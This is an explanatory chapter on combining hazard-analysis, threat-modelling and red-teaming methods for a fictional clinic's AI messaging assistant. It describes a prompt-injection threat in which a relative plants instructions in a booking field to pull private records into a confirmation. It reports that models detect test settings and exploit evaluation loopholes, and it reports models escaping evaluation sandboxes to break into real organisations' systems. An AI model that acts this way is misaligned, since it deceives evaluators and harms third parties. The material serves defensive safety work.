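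Microsoft wants a threat record to describe the attacker, any preconditions, the attacker's actions, and the consequences for assets and users. The preconditions are the most useful part of T1 because the clinic can remove them. The brother needs an assistant that can write any text in the reason field and a confirmation that sends that text back to him. Limiting the field to a fixed list of reasons would remove both preconditions.

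*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, gives a strong reason to start there instead of with the model. It argues that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume that the model will produce arbitrary output, and that if the input also contains private information, the model will output that too. The clinic's assistant receives both untrusted input and private information in every message.

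Nobody can promise that the model will ignore instructions in documents, so the assurance need is that no detail from a record reaches anyone without the right to see it, whatever the model writes. The technician can test this without the model by putting a dummy patient's diagnosis into an appointment request by hand and checking whether it appears in the confirmation. A new version of the model would not invalidate that test.

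### When an opponent chooses the cause

Multiplying the probabilities in a fault tree is valid when faults coincide by chance, but an attacker can make them happen together. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a program that tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the attacker can then repeat whatever worked. A record with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the system will be safe next month, because someone may have published the trick by then.

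Microsoft has a different objection to multiplying impact by likelihood. In a system with very many users, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft proposes setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. The argument from scale does not apply to the clinic, whose 50,000 messages a year would produce a one-in-a-million event once in 20 years. The clinic still has good reason to follow the advice for T1, because it can't sensibly estimate the likelihood. T1 has never happened there, and whether it will depends on what the brother wants and knows.

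STRIDE would probably not reveal T2, in which patients overstate their symptoms to get earlier appointments, because nobody spoofs, leaks or overloads anything. Microsoft concedes that STRIDE can miss design flaws and is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, which includes questioning assumptions such as "all authenticated users have benign intent". The clinic's practice manager could identify T2 just by remembering how some patients exaggerate a sore throat on the telephone to be seen before the weekend.

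About four of the 200 messages a day are urgent. If 3% of the other 196 senders learn which words get an early appointment and use them, the assistant adds about six false alarms to the urgent list, more than the number of real emergencies. Patients with real emergencies wait longer, and the nurses begin to doubt the ratings.

Messages from before the launch would contain little of this exaggeration, because patients had not yet learned what the assistant responds to. A test on those messages would show a low miss rate but provide almost no evidence about T2. Patients who write in a second language (L2) would also be the least likely to know the right words. The clinic needs to show that a nurse reaches the truly urgent messages in time even when a stated share of the others are exaggerated. It can add exaggerated dummy messages to a test and, after launch, count how often nurses downgrade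 an urgent rating.

### Borrowing other people's attackers

A small clinic can easily imagine the brother's motive, but it will not think of every technical method he could use. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, collects methods from real incidents and from realistic demonstrations by red teams (MITRE, 2023). MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. One case study describes an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. The entries consist of tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them.

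MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it to work. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels partly make up for the frequencies that the clinic lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that, in a variety of operations, they hid instructions in documents to change a system's behaviour and extract private data. By MITRE's definition, the general method behind T1 is at least demonstrated, so the clinic should not dismiss it as speculative.

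A "feasible" label is a weaker reason to set a technique aside than it seems. A technique gets the "realized" label only after a victim has reported it, so attackers may already be using one that is still labelled "feasible".

The list also goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, not counting sub-techniques, and by August 2026 it had 101, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?* by the security company Expel. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and more coverage of AI agents, which take actions with less human oversight. The clinic's assistant books appointments by itself, so the added coverage of agents is relevant to it. The clinic's consultant should check the list again at each review.

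### Setting up a red team

Red teaming takes its name from a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from there through Cold War simulations to computer security, and complain that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. They think a red team should question a project from the start, including whether it needs AI at all, and should study how people might game the system or rely on it too much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues also report that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, so the clinic has to write down for itself what its red team will do.

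Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, decide what to test by starting from the harm that could occur and working backwards to ways of causing it. The clinic starts from three harms: a record reaches the wrong person, an urgent patient waits too long, and a patient receives a wrong dose.

The testers should attack the whole system. In one of Microsoft's operations, the weak point of an AI video-processing product was an outdated piece of ordinary software. So the clinic's testers send messages through the portal as dummy patients and read the results on the nurse's screen, where faults in the connector would show as well as faults in the model.

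They also have to decide which version to test. The AI company OpenAI runs campaigns with outside testers, and its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* points out that testing a model without its safety measures can reveal new risks but not the gaps in those measures. The clinic can run some tests with the dose checker off and the rest with it on.

Choosing the testers matters as much. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats who is on the team, what access they have and what instructions they get as the main design decisions. Bullwinkel and colleagues let a language model judge simple results, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but find this less reliable in medicine and use experts there. One of the clinic's doctors should therefore read the drafts.

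Somebody who writes English as a second language should also take part, since most testing covers only English, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals of harmful requests carried over surprisingly well between languages. This gives little reassurance about L2, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from recognising an emergency described in unusual words.

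Some testers should act as ordinary users instead of attackers. Microsoft's team also imitates users who run into failures by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker does. At the clinic, two of the four testers play confused, worried or talkative patients. They choose each message based on the last answer, which software testers call exploratory testing.

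Suppose the four testers work six hours each and send 400 messages. For every attempt, they record the kind of person they were playing, the exact text, the version of the model, the output and the harm it could do. They include failed attempts so that there is a full record of what they tried. They repeat anything interesting, because the same input can produce different outputs. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times.

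### A dose from the wrong person

In the last hour, the nurse plays a patient who asks about her painkillers in nine messages over an imaginary week. In the second message, she mentions that her sister takes two tablets three times a day. The draft reply to the ninth message tells her to carry on with that dose, but the dose in her record is one tablet twice a day. The dose checker is on but gives no warning, because it looks for amounts in milligrams. This is finding T3: in long exchanges, a draft gives a dose that is not in the record.

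The nurse repeats the exchange 50 times and gets the sister's dose six times, a rate of 12%. At that rate, a tester who tried the exchange once would have an 88% chance of missing the error, and would need 24 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The team could not have predicted T3 from any document at the clinic. The table of data flows lists "message, record extracts and instructions" as what the connector sends, but omits the earlier messages of the same conversation, which it also sends. Even with a correct table, the team would not have known that the model confuses two people after nine messages. Microsoft's team was similarly surprised by a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused written requests for illegal content, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words on a picture.

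T3 produces the same kind of wrong draft as F4, the made-up dose, and adds a condition under which the clinic can reproduce it. Ahmad and colleagues list automated evaluations among the products of red teaming, and the clinic can likewise turn the nurse's exchange into a set of long conversations to run whenever the model company changes the model.

Majumdar and colleagues insist that somebody also check whether a fix creates new problems. The technician's first idea is to stop sending the model earlier messages. This removes the sister's dose, but when a patient answers a question with "yes, the second one", the model no longer has the context to interpret her reply.

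### When the testers find nothing

If the 400 messages were a random sample of future messages and none produced a leaked record, the clinic could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of messages cause a leak, which still allows about 370 leaks a year. But this figure does not apply to deliberate attacks, because the testers did not choose their messages at random and the brother would not either.

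The clinic has learned that four people, using the ideas they had, did not find a leak in 24 hours of work on one version. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any output that a model has some chance of producing. They therefore see the goal of security as making attacks cost more than they are worth. A red team that finds no leak gives a rough lower limit on that cost, at least for attackers with no better ideas than the testers.

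The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This finding is about the most capable general-purpose systems, and nobody knows whether it applies to the clinic's assistant. Still, it takes little effort to give the dummy patients ordinary names and full medical histories instead of calling them "Test 1" and "Test 2".

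### Hazards in the test itself

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their own tests had caused harm. OpenAI (2026) reported that models in an evaluation of hacking skills had escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The environment's only outside connection was a service for installing software packages, and the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online without Anthropic or its evaluation partner knowing.

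In both cases the damage came from the evaluation, not from a customer's use of a product, so a search for risks limited to the product would have missed it. Anthropic concludes that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

The clinic's assistant has far less power, but its tests run through the live portal, the real calendar and the list the nurses are working on. If 40 of the 400 test messages ask for an appointment, the assistant takes 40 slots from patients. A dummy message about chest pain can delay a nurse's response to a real one. The clinic also plants drafts with wrong doses to see whether nurses catch them, and a patient could receive one if a dummy record is linked to a real portal account. The clinic therefore needs a separate calendar for tests, dummy accounts that aren't linked to real people, and a way for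 nurses to drop a test message as soon as they rate it.

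## Which methods to combine and in what order

The clinic's searches produced 14 findings, and each method found something the others missed. The clinic is invented, so this result is not evidence about how the methods perform in practice. Researchers have also compared methods on real systems, mostly in process plants, vehicles and health services. Their studies are small, but in most of them one method missed a large share of what a second method found.

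### What one workshop misses

The most useful study, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), took place in a London service much like the clinic, where pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The pharmacists test each patient's blood every six to eight weeks and use software to help set the dose.

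On one day, the same facilitators ran a SWIFT workshop and then one using HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, and no participant attended both. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six.

Two of the researchers then compared the lists. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial match. Of the 72 HFMEA risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list and 14 had a partial match. More than half of the risks on each list had no match on the other.

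The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT list fully matched none of these, partially matched five, and lacked the other seven, which included writing down the wrong dose. If the service had 190 risks, as Potts and colleagues roughly estimated, the two workshops together found fewer than 60% of them.

Both groups' lists also largely omitted communication with other services, especially GPs, which earlier incident investigations and interviews had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned needle safety, or a mismatch between the electronic record and the paper record that patients carry. Potts and colleagues largely attribute these omissions to the diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's own control.

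The clinic's table of data flows has the same weakness, because it leaves out the local hospital. Suppose a hospital doctor halves a patient's dose on Friday and the letter about the change reaches the clinic on Wednesday. Until then the clinic's live record is wrong, so a dose checker that reads it will approve the old dose. None of the clinic's methods would reveal this unless somebody added the hospital to the table.

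Potts and colleagues could not separate the effect of the method from that of the people, because a different group used each method and the HFMEA group had more time. They cite an experiment by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. The groups described the process similarly but identified only a few of the same risks, and they rated the severity of those differently. Much of the gap between SWIFT and HFMEA may therefore come from the participants. A team that adds a second method should bring in different people for it, which helps whether the gap comes from the method or the people.

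### Checks against real accidents

Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, examined HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. Teams independently analysed the same object, and Suokas compared their results with those from other methods and with accident records. The analyses produced a lot of valuable information but had obvious omissions. He attributes these partly to the searches being heuristic, meaning that they guide analysts' judgement but do not lead every analyst to the same answer.

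Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, estimated how many contributing causes the methods miss. They collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged which of the causes a plant-wide analysis would have identified. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which examines operators' steps for possible mistakes), and the management oversight and risk tree (which looks for failings in management).

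| Part of the plant | Share of causes the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| People | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken beliefs about the state of the process. These figures are probably too high, because nobody ran the methods. Someone who already knows that a valve stuck will easily believe that a HAZOP would have identified that possibility.

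### STPA against older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in three groups of seven look for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system, after two hours of training per method.

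| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but still produced the most requirements per hour. Its groups may have been short of time, because each session was limited to two hours. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. The experiment therefore shows which method gave beginners the longest list, but not how much the lists overlapped.

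*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) shows how far FMEA and STPA overlap in a case study of a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. One author applied FMEA and found 21 hazards, and another applied STPA and found 22. According to the paper's table of matches, 11 of the STPA hazards correspond to 13 of the FMEA ones, because two of the STPA entries are broader. Of the 30 distinct hazards, only STPA found 11 and only FMEA found eight.

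The differences mostly follow from what each method prompts the analyst to consider. Only the STPA analyst listed the car braking unnecessarily, because STPA prompts the analyst to consider what happens if a controller gives a command wrongly. Only the FMEA analyst listed failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, and an attacker imitating a measuring device. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it relies on a driver noticing a warning and reacting to it. The comparison also has the same difficulty as Potts and colleagues' study, since the FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience and the STPA analyst had at most five.

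Other comparisons reach different conclusions about whether STPA is better. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors it over functional hazard analysis, a method for working out what happens if each function of a system fails. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* applies STPA and HAZOP to the same design for port machinery and finds both well suited. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a study by Leveson and colleagues of aircraft wheel brakes, in which STPA revealed hazards that the aviation industry's usual process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so a similar result from an independent team would be more persuasive.

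### Does this evidence apply to AI?

None of these studies ran two methods on the same language-model system and counted the overlap, and there may be no published study that did. The container handling study is probably the closest, but it analysed a design on paper. Researchers who adapt methods to machine learning tend to choose one and argue for it. Qi and colleagues started with HAZOP because it is easier to conduct and communicate than STPA. That could be true even if STPA is "arguably more effective" for complex systems, as *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which extends the method, claims.

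The reasons for the omissions probably carry over to the clinic's assistant, since pharmacists, engineers and nurses also forget things, and any team overlooks what its diagram leaves out. The percentages are less useful, because the methods did best on physical equipment and the assistant has hardly any. If half its hazards concerned people and half concerned management and information, Suokas and Pyy's rates would give a coverage of 41%. That figure is a guess based on plants of the 1980s, but it is a good reason not to assume 55%.

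Each study compared one way of analysing a description with another, so the studies don't show how much red teaming adds to an analysis. This matters for learned models, since the clinic discovered the dose from the patient's sister (finding T3) only by using the assistant. Rismani and colleagues also warn that AI systems differ greatly, so a result for a simple linear model may not hold for an opaque generative one.

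### The coverage of two methods together

A team adds a second method to find what the first one missed. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the mathematics of this for faults in programs, and it applies equally to hazards.

Suppose that method A finds hazard *i* with probability *aᵢ* and method B finds it with probability *bᵢ*. If the two teams work separately, both miss it with probability (1 − *aᵢ*)(1 − *bᵢ*). Let *a* and *b* be the average detection rates over all hazards, and let *c* be the covariance of the two rates, which is positive if the methods tend to find the same hazards easy and negative if one does well where the other does badly. Averaging over the hazards gives

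joint coverage = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *c*.

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the joint coverage is 0.8 when *c* = 0, 0.7 when *c* = +0.1, and 0.9 when *c* = −0.1. The pair misses 30% of the hazards when *c* = +0.1 but 10% when *c* = −0.1, although each method's average coverage is the same in both cases.

To see where the covariance comes from, suppose that half of the clinic's hazards are in its data flows and half are in people's work, and that a HAZOP finds 90% of the data hazards and 30% of the others. The clinic can add one of several methods.

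| Added to the HAZOP | Finds data hazards | Finds people hazards | Average | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method with opposite strengths | 17% | 83% | 50% | 90% |
| A method equally good at both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| A second HAZOP by another team | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| A method with similar strengths | 83% | 17% | 50% | 70% |

HAZOP has the best average in the table, but two of the weaker methods add more than a second HAZOP does. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating a method always gives less than the figure calculated by assuming independence, which is 84% in this example, unless the method finds every fault equally easily. They also show that a team with no preference between methods, whether used once or repeated, should spread its effort over them as evenly as possible. If one method is much better than the rest, repeating it can be the right choice,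 as the last two rows show.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, then had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 others by running the programs. In one program, the average reader missed 44% of the faults and the average tester missed 49%. If their misses had been independent, a reader and a tester together would have missed 21.7%. The actual figure was 17.9%, because readers and testers had different weaknesses. For instance, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed. Two readers together would have missed 25.3%.

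In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, so a reader and a tester together would have missed 19.9% of the faults, instead of the 19.4% expected with zero covariance. Two readers would have missed more, 23.5%. The covariances are rough estimates because each program had only eight faults.

The researchers could calculate *c* only because they had planted the faults and so knew all of them. The clinic doesn't know all its hazards, so it has to judge from how the methods work whether the same hazards are likely to be hard to find with each. The formula also counts every hazard equally. Littlewood and colleagues give a second version that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and the clinic could similarly weight its hazards by severity.

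### How the methods differ

*The role of safety analysis in accident prevention* (Suokas, 1988) sorts methods by what they search for and how they search. For an AI system, it also matters where the knowledge behind a method comes from and when a team can first use the method.

| Method | Starts from | Examines | Knowledge comes from | When a team can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a checklist | A concern or a prompt | The whole system, in general terms | The people present and published lists | From the first idea |
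| Incident records | Something that went wrong | A sequence of events | Experience of past use, often elsewhere | From the first idea, and throughout use |
| SWIFT | A "what if" question | A large piece of the work | The people present | From an outline design |
| STPA | Losses | Commands, decisions and feedback | Who controls what, and what they know | From an outline design |
| FMEA | A failure of one part | Each part or function | The design and engineers' experience | From a design with named parts |
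| HAZOP | A guide word | Each flow between parts | The design and the team's experience | From a detailed design |
| Threat modelling | An attacker's aim | Entry points and trust boundaries | The design and catalogues of attacks | From a diagram of the data flows |
| Fault tree | One bad event | Combinations of causes | The design, earlier findings and failure rates | From a detailed design |
| Red teaming | A harm to bring about, or free exploration | The running system | What the system actually does | Once a version runs |

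FMEA and HAZOP have very similar rows in the table. The same engineers would probably attend both and use the same diagram, so the clinic should expect a positive covariance between the two methods and little gain from doing both in full. STPA uses some of the same knowledge but examines decisions instead of parts, so it should miss different things. Red teaming is the only method in the table that uses evidence of how the clinic's own assistant behaves before patients use it. It is poor at finding slow problems such as the growing backlog (S3), which no tester would see in a six-hour session.

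These are judgements about likely covariance, not measurements. A HAZOP team with an unusually perceptive nurse might find most of what an STPA would, in which case the second method would add little.

### Combinations in practice

Most published combinations pass results from one method to the next, while others run methods side by side and compare the lists. Passing results on makes the second analysis quicker and deeper, but the second team may never consider a hazard that the first team missed. Separate searches cover a wider range of hazards, provided that neither team sees the other's list too early.

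**FMEA and fault trees** are the classic pair. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a study of connected cars, describes FMEA as bottom-up and fault trees as top-down. Sulaman and colleagues explain that FMEA can analyse only a single cause of an effect, and that a fault tree can make up for this. The severe effects from the FMEA become the tree's top events, and the failure modes become its basic events. The tree then shows which failures are dangerous together.

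The clinic team drew a fault tree for a wrong dose and found that the old medication list could cause errors in both the draft and the dose checker. The team can now add that cause to the FMEA row for each. But nobody draws a tree for an event that is missing from the FMEA, so the results of combining the two methods still depend on how the team chose its top events.

**STPA and FMEA** can help each other in a similar way. An STPA identifies the system's essential safeguards and feedback, and an FMEA of those few parts identifies how each could fail. For S3, the clinic decided that the medical director needs a daily count of unanswered messages. An FMEA of the counter would check which messages it leaves out. If it counts only the messages on the nurses' screens, it misses those that the connector discards when its queue is full (F3), and the director would see a reassuringly low number on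 the worst day of the year.

This pairing has some support in medicine. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* applies STPA to a treatment in which staff make a new radiation plan during the session, and notes that earlier analyses of similar commercial systems had used FMEA. It cites a report by American medical physicists which found that radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. If the same is true of AI in clinics, an FMEA of the software alone would miss the sources of most errors.

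*The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) proposes pairing STPA with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to an unexpected result. At the clinic, for example, slightly longer messages, a slightly slower nurse and doctors who are slightly harder to reach might together cause a problem without anyone making an unsafe decision. STPA could plausibly miss this. However, Slater argues for the combination without testing it, so the clinic has no evidence that adding FRAM would be worth the effort.

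**Safety and security together.** A team can also analyse accidents and attacks together, because both can lead to the same harm. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* distinguishes methods for failures, for malicious attacks and for both, and proposes a combined method for cars. For instance, the clinic's full queue (F3) would be one hazard with an accidental and a deliberate cause, and the same safeguard might deal with both.

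Ranking attacks and failures together by risk priority number can put a severe attack last. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA worksheet, an attack that imitates a measuring device has the top severity rating of 5. But the analyst rated its probability 1 and its detectability 3, so its risk priority number is 15, the lowest of the 21 rows. A team that worked through the rows in order of that number would reach the attack last. A joint list is sensible if the clinic ranks the attacks by impact alone, as it does for T1.

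**Analysis and testing** also combine well, because tests can check the claims an analysis produces. Wang and Wagner (2018), in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development*, joined STPA to behaviour-driven development, in which a team writes tests as short descriptions of a situation and the expected response. They compared this with ordinary acceptance testing in an experiment with 44 students. For finding S4, the clinic could write: "Given that the model company has released a new version, when a patient sends a message, then the old version rates it until the tests are complete." A nurse who could not review a page of code can read that sentence and object to it.

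### A proposal for industrial AI

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes combining four methods. Colin Chambers, a researcher at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, adapts each method to AI and applies it to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. The HSE funded the work, but the proposal is not HSE policy.

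The HAZOP adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For example, "misinterpretation" leads to the scenario of a vehicle mistaking a shiny floor for open space. FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks how critical each failure is, adds failure modes such as contaminated training data. The fault tree works back from a collision. Insufficient or biased training data appears under two of its branches, so it could disable both route planning and obstacle detection.

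The fourth method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), multiplies the frequency of one starting event by the probability that each safeguard fails. Chambers begins with a navigation error caused by drift, which is a worsening of the model's performance as conditions change. The worksheet uses an assumed frequency of one such error every ten years.

| Safeguard | Assumed chance of failure |
|---|---|
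| Software that notices anomalies and stops the vehicle | 1 in 10 |
| Operator who takes over remotely | 1 in 10 |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser sensors | 1 in 100 |
| Emergency stop button | 1 in 10 |

The product is one collision in a million years, which is ten times better than the target. Chambers warns that this may be optimistic, because the anomaly detector could share a blind spot with the main AI if both learned from similar data. The stop button counts as independent because it does not rely on AI software, but somebody has to press it. If an operator too tired to take over would also fail to press it, the estimate becomes one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. If the anomaly detector also fails along with the main AI, the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years.

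The four methods fit together well. Drift is a guide word in the HAZOP, a cause in the fault tree and the starting event in the LOPA, so an engineer can follow one concern from a question in the HAZOP to a number in the LOPA. However, the worksheets are conceptual and leave out hardware faults, and Chambers does not count what each method added. The worksheets show that engineers can adapt familiar methods, but they provide no evidence that using four methods finds more risks than using two.

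### What developers of general-purpose AI do

The clinic might hope the model company has already done this work. In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice, which Touzet and colleagues report explicitly calls for signatories to model systemic risks. They define risk modelling as setting out the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. This is broader than testing a model and resembles the combination of backward analysis and measurement that the clinic needs.

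Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that published practice falls short of this. They wrote that public risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely limited to measurements of what a model can do. They argue that a capability is a source of risk and that its score is one input to a risk estimate. For example, one cannot tell from a high score on a hacking test who would use the model, against whom, or what would stop them. The published scenarios usually covered one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and stopped before the final harm.

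Several developers and researchers have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case does not aim to list every scenario, so it cannot replace the search for them. Mylius argues that without a systematic method of finding hazards, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers every significant risk. Both want the search for hazards to come first and the safety case to use its results.

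The clinic therefore cannot rely on the model company for its list of hazards. Even a thorough analysis of catastrophic misuse would not cover an old medication list or a receptionist's calendar. The company's reports can still help show which attacks have worked on its models and what changed in the latest version.

### An order for the clinic's assistant

For a system like the clinic's, a reasonable default is to start with methods that need little detail about the system, then examine the design, and then test. Each step produces something the next can use, but the clinic should not share earlier findings with later teams until those teams have listed their own.

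| Step | Method | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map of the system and its surroundings | Data flows, controllers, neighbouring organisations |
| 2 | Interviews, checklist and past incidents | Losses, worries, groups of patients to consider |
| 3 | STPA | Safeguards and feedback that the clinic depends on |
| 4 | HAZOP | Faults in data flows, with causes |
| 5 | Threat modelling | Attackers, their routes and the conditions they need |
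| 6 | Fault tree for the worst events | Shared causes, and probabilities worth measuring |
| 7 | Red teaming and planned tests | Measured rates, surprises, corrections to the map |

The map comes first because every later method will miss whatever it leaves out, as the London pharmacists' diagram showed. It should include the hospital, the pharmacy and the relatives who write for patients, even though the clinic controls none of them. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly, so the clinic keeps a page for them. Since the clinic has bought a finished product, the nurses can spend an hour trying it with invented patients before anyone draws the map.

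**Interviews** come next because they need few resources and bring in people who will not sit through a HAZOP, including patients. They also establish which losses matter. The clinic should ask about delayed or misdirected messages from before it had an assistant, since Potts and colleagues found risks in past incidents that their workshops had missed. If people have already seen a worksheet, they may leave out a worry that doesn't fit its columns. In London, the HFMEA group raised the wider problem of patients' understanding but set it aside because it didn't fit the worksheet.

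**STPA** comes before HAZOP because it needs only a rough design, which is still easy to change. After STPA, the clinic may decide to require a nurse's approval for some bookings, which would change the flows that a HAZOP examines. The medical director, the practice manager and one nurse should take part, and they can begin with the losses that involve death or injury.

The **HAZOP** then covers the flows in detail, with the technician and the other nurse. They receive the map and the list of losses but not the unsafe control actions from the STPA, so that they search independently. When they finish, the two groups compare lists. The default order has no full FMEA because it would mostly repeat the HAZOP, so the clinic uses FMEA only for parts that a safeguard depends on, such as the dose checker and the backlog counter. For a less risky system, such as one that only answers questions about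 opening hours, SWIFT could replace both STPA and HAZOP.

**Threat modelling** comes after the HAZOP because it uses the data flows that the HAZOP team has corrected. It needs a security consultant for only one afternoon, and doing it earlier would waste some of that time on a wrong diagram. The consultant should still ask about motives before reading the HAZOP's findings, or the attacks they identify may just be the same accidents caused deliberately.

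A **fault tree** is worthwhile only for a severe event with several safeguards against it, such as a patient acting on a wrong dose. It comes after the other analyses because it combines the causes found in them, including deliberate ones, and before the tests because it shows which probabilities matter. In the wrong-dose tree, the key probability is that the nurse's check fails, so the clinic should measure that first.

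**Live testing** comes last because it needs a version that works the way the clinic will use it, but it has to finish before patients depend on the assistant. Some testers check what the analyses predicted, such as worse ratings for patients who write in a second language (L2). Others explore freely without seeing the list, since they are the clinic's best chance of finding something like T3. Surprises are then added to the map. After T3, for example, the HAZOP team would examine the earlier messages of a conversation as a new flow.

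After launch, a new version of the model, a change to the practice manager's instructions or a serious complaint should restart the affected steps. Chambers warns that reassessment at fixed intervals or after such triggers can miss risks that change gradually. For example, a slow rise in the number of patients who write in a second language would not trigger a reassessment, so somebody at the clinic also has to compare the ratings for different groups every month.

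## Merging the findings into one list of needs

The clinic's searches produced findings L1 to L3 from the interview, F1 to F4 from FMEA and HAZOP, S1 to S4 from STPA, and T1 to T3 from threat modelling and red teaming. The assurance plan needs a single list. If the practice manager copied all 14 findings onto one page, some hazards would appear twice, and others would look like repeats even though they need separate safeguards.

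### Why the lists do not add up

Each method produces a different kind of finding. FMEA lists failures, HAZOP lists deviations, fault trees show combinations of causes, STPA identifies unsafe control actions, taxonomies give broad themes, and red teaming produces a log of what the system did when it was tested. The same problem can therefore appear as a failure, a cause and a theme.

In *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process*, a master's thesis on a car safety standard, Mallya (2015) worked out which parts of an FMEA correspond to which parts of an STPA.

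| FMEA | STPA | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Control action | Partly, because one variant of FMEA counts passing on data as a function, and STPA examines data later |
| Failure mode | Unsafe control action | Well, but the two methods use different categories |
| Effect | Hazard and loss | Well, but STPA starts here and FMEA arrives here later |
| Cause | Causal factor | Partly, because STPA gives more guidance on where to look |
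| Recommended action | Safety constraint | Well |
| Severity, occurrence and detection scores | Nothing | Not at all |

One of her examples is the battery of a hybrid car, which a controller connects by closing a set of switches. An STPA can contain the entry "the controller sends the command too late", with the hazard that the car slows unexpectedly on a highway. An FMEA can list "too slow" as a failure of the function "close the switches". These entries are easy to match. But the FMEA variant also has categories for erratic and uneven behaviour, which have no explicit counterpart in STPA, so some failures on the FMEA list will have no match on the STPA list.

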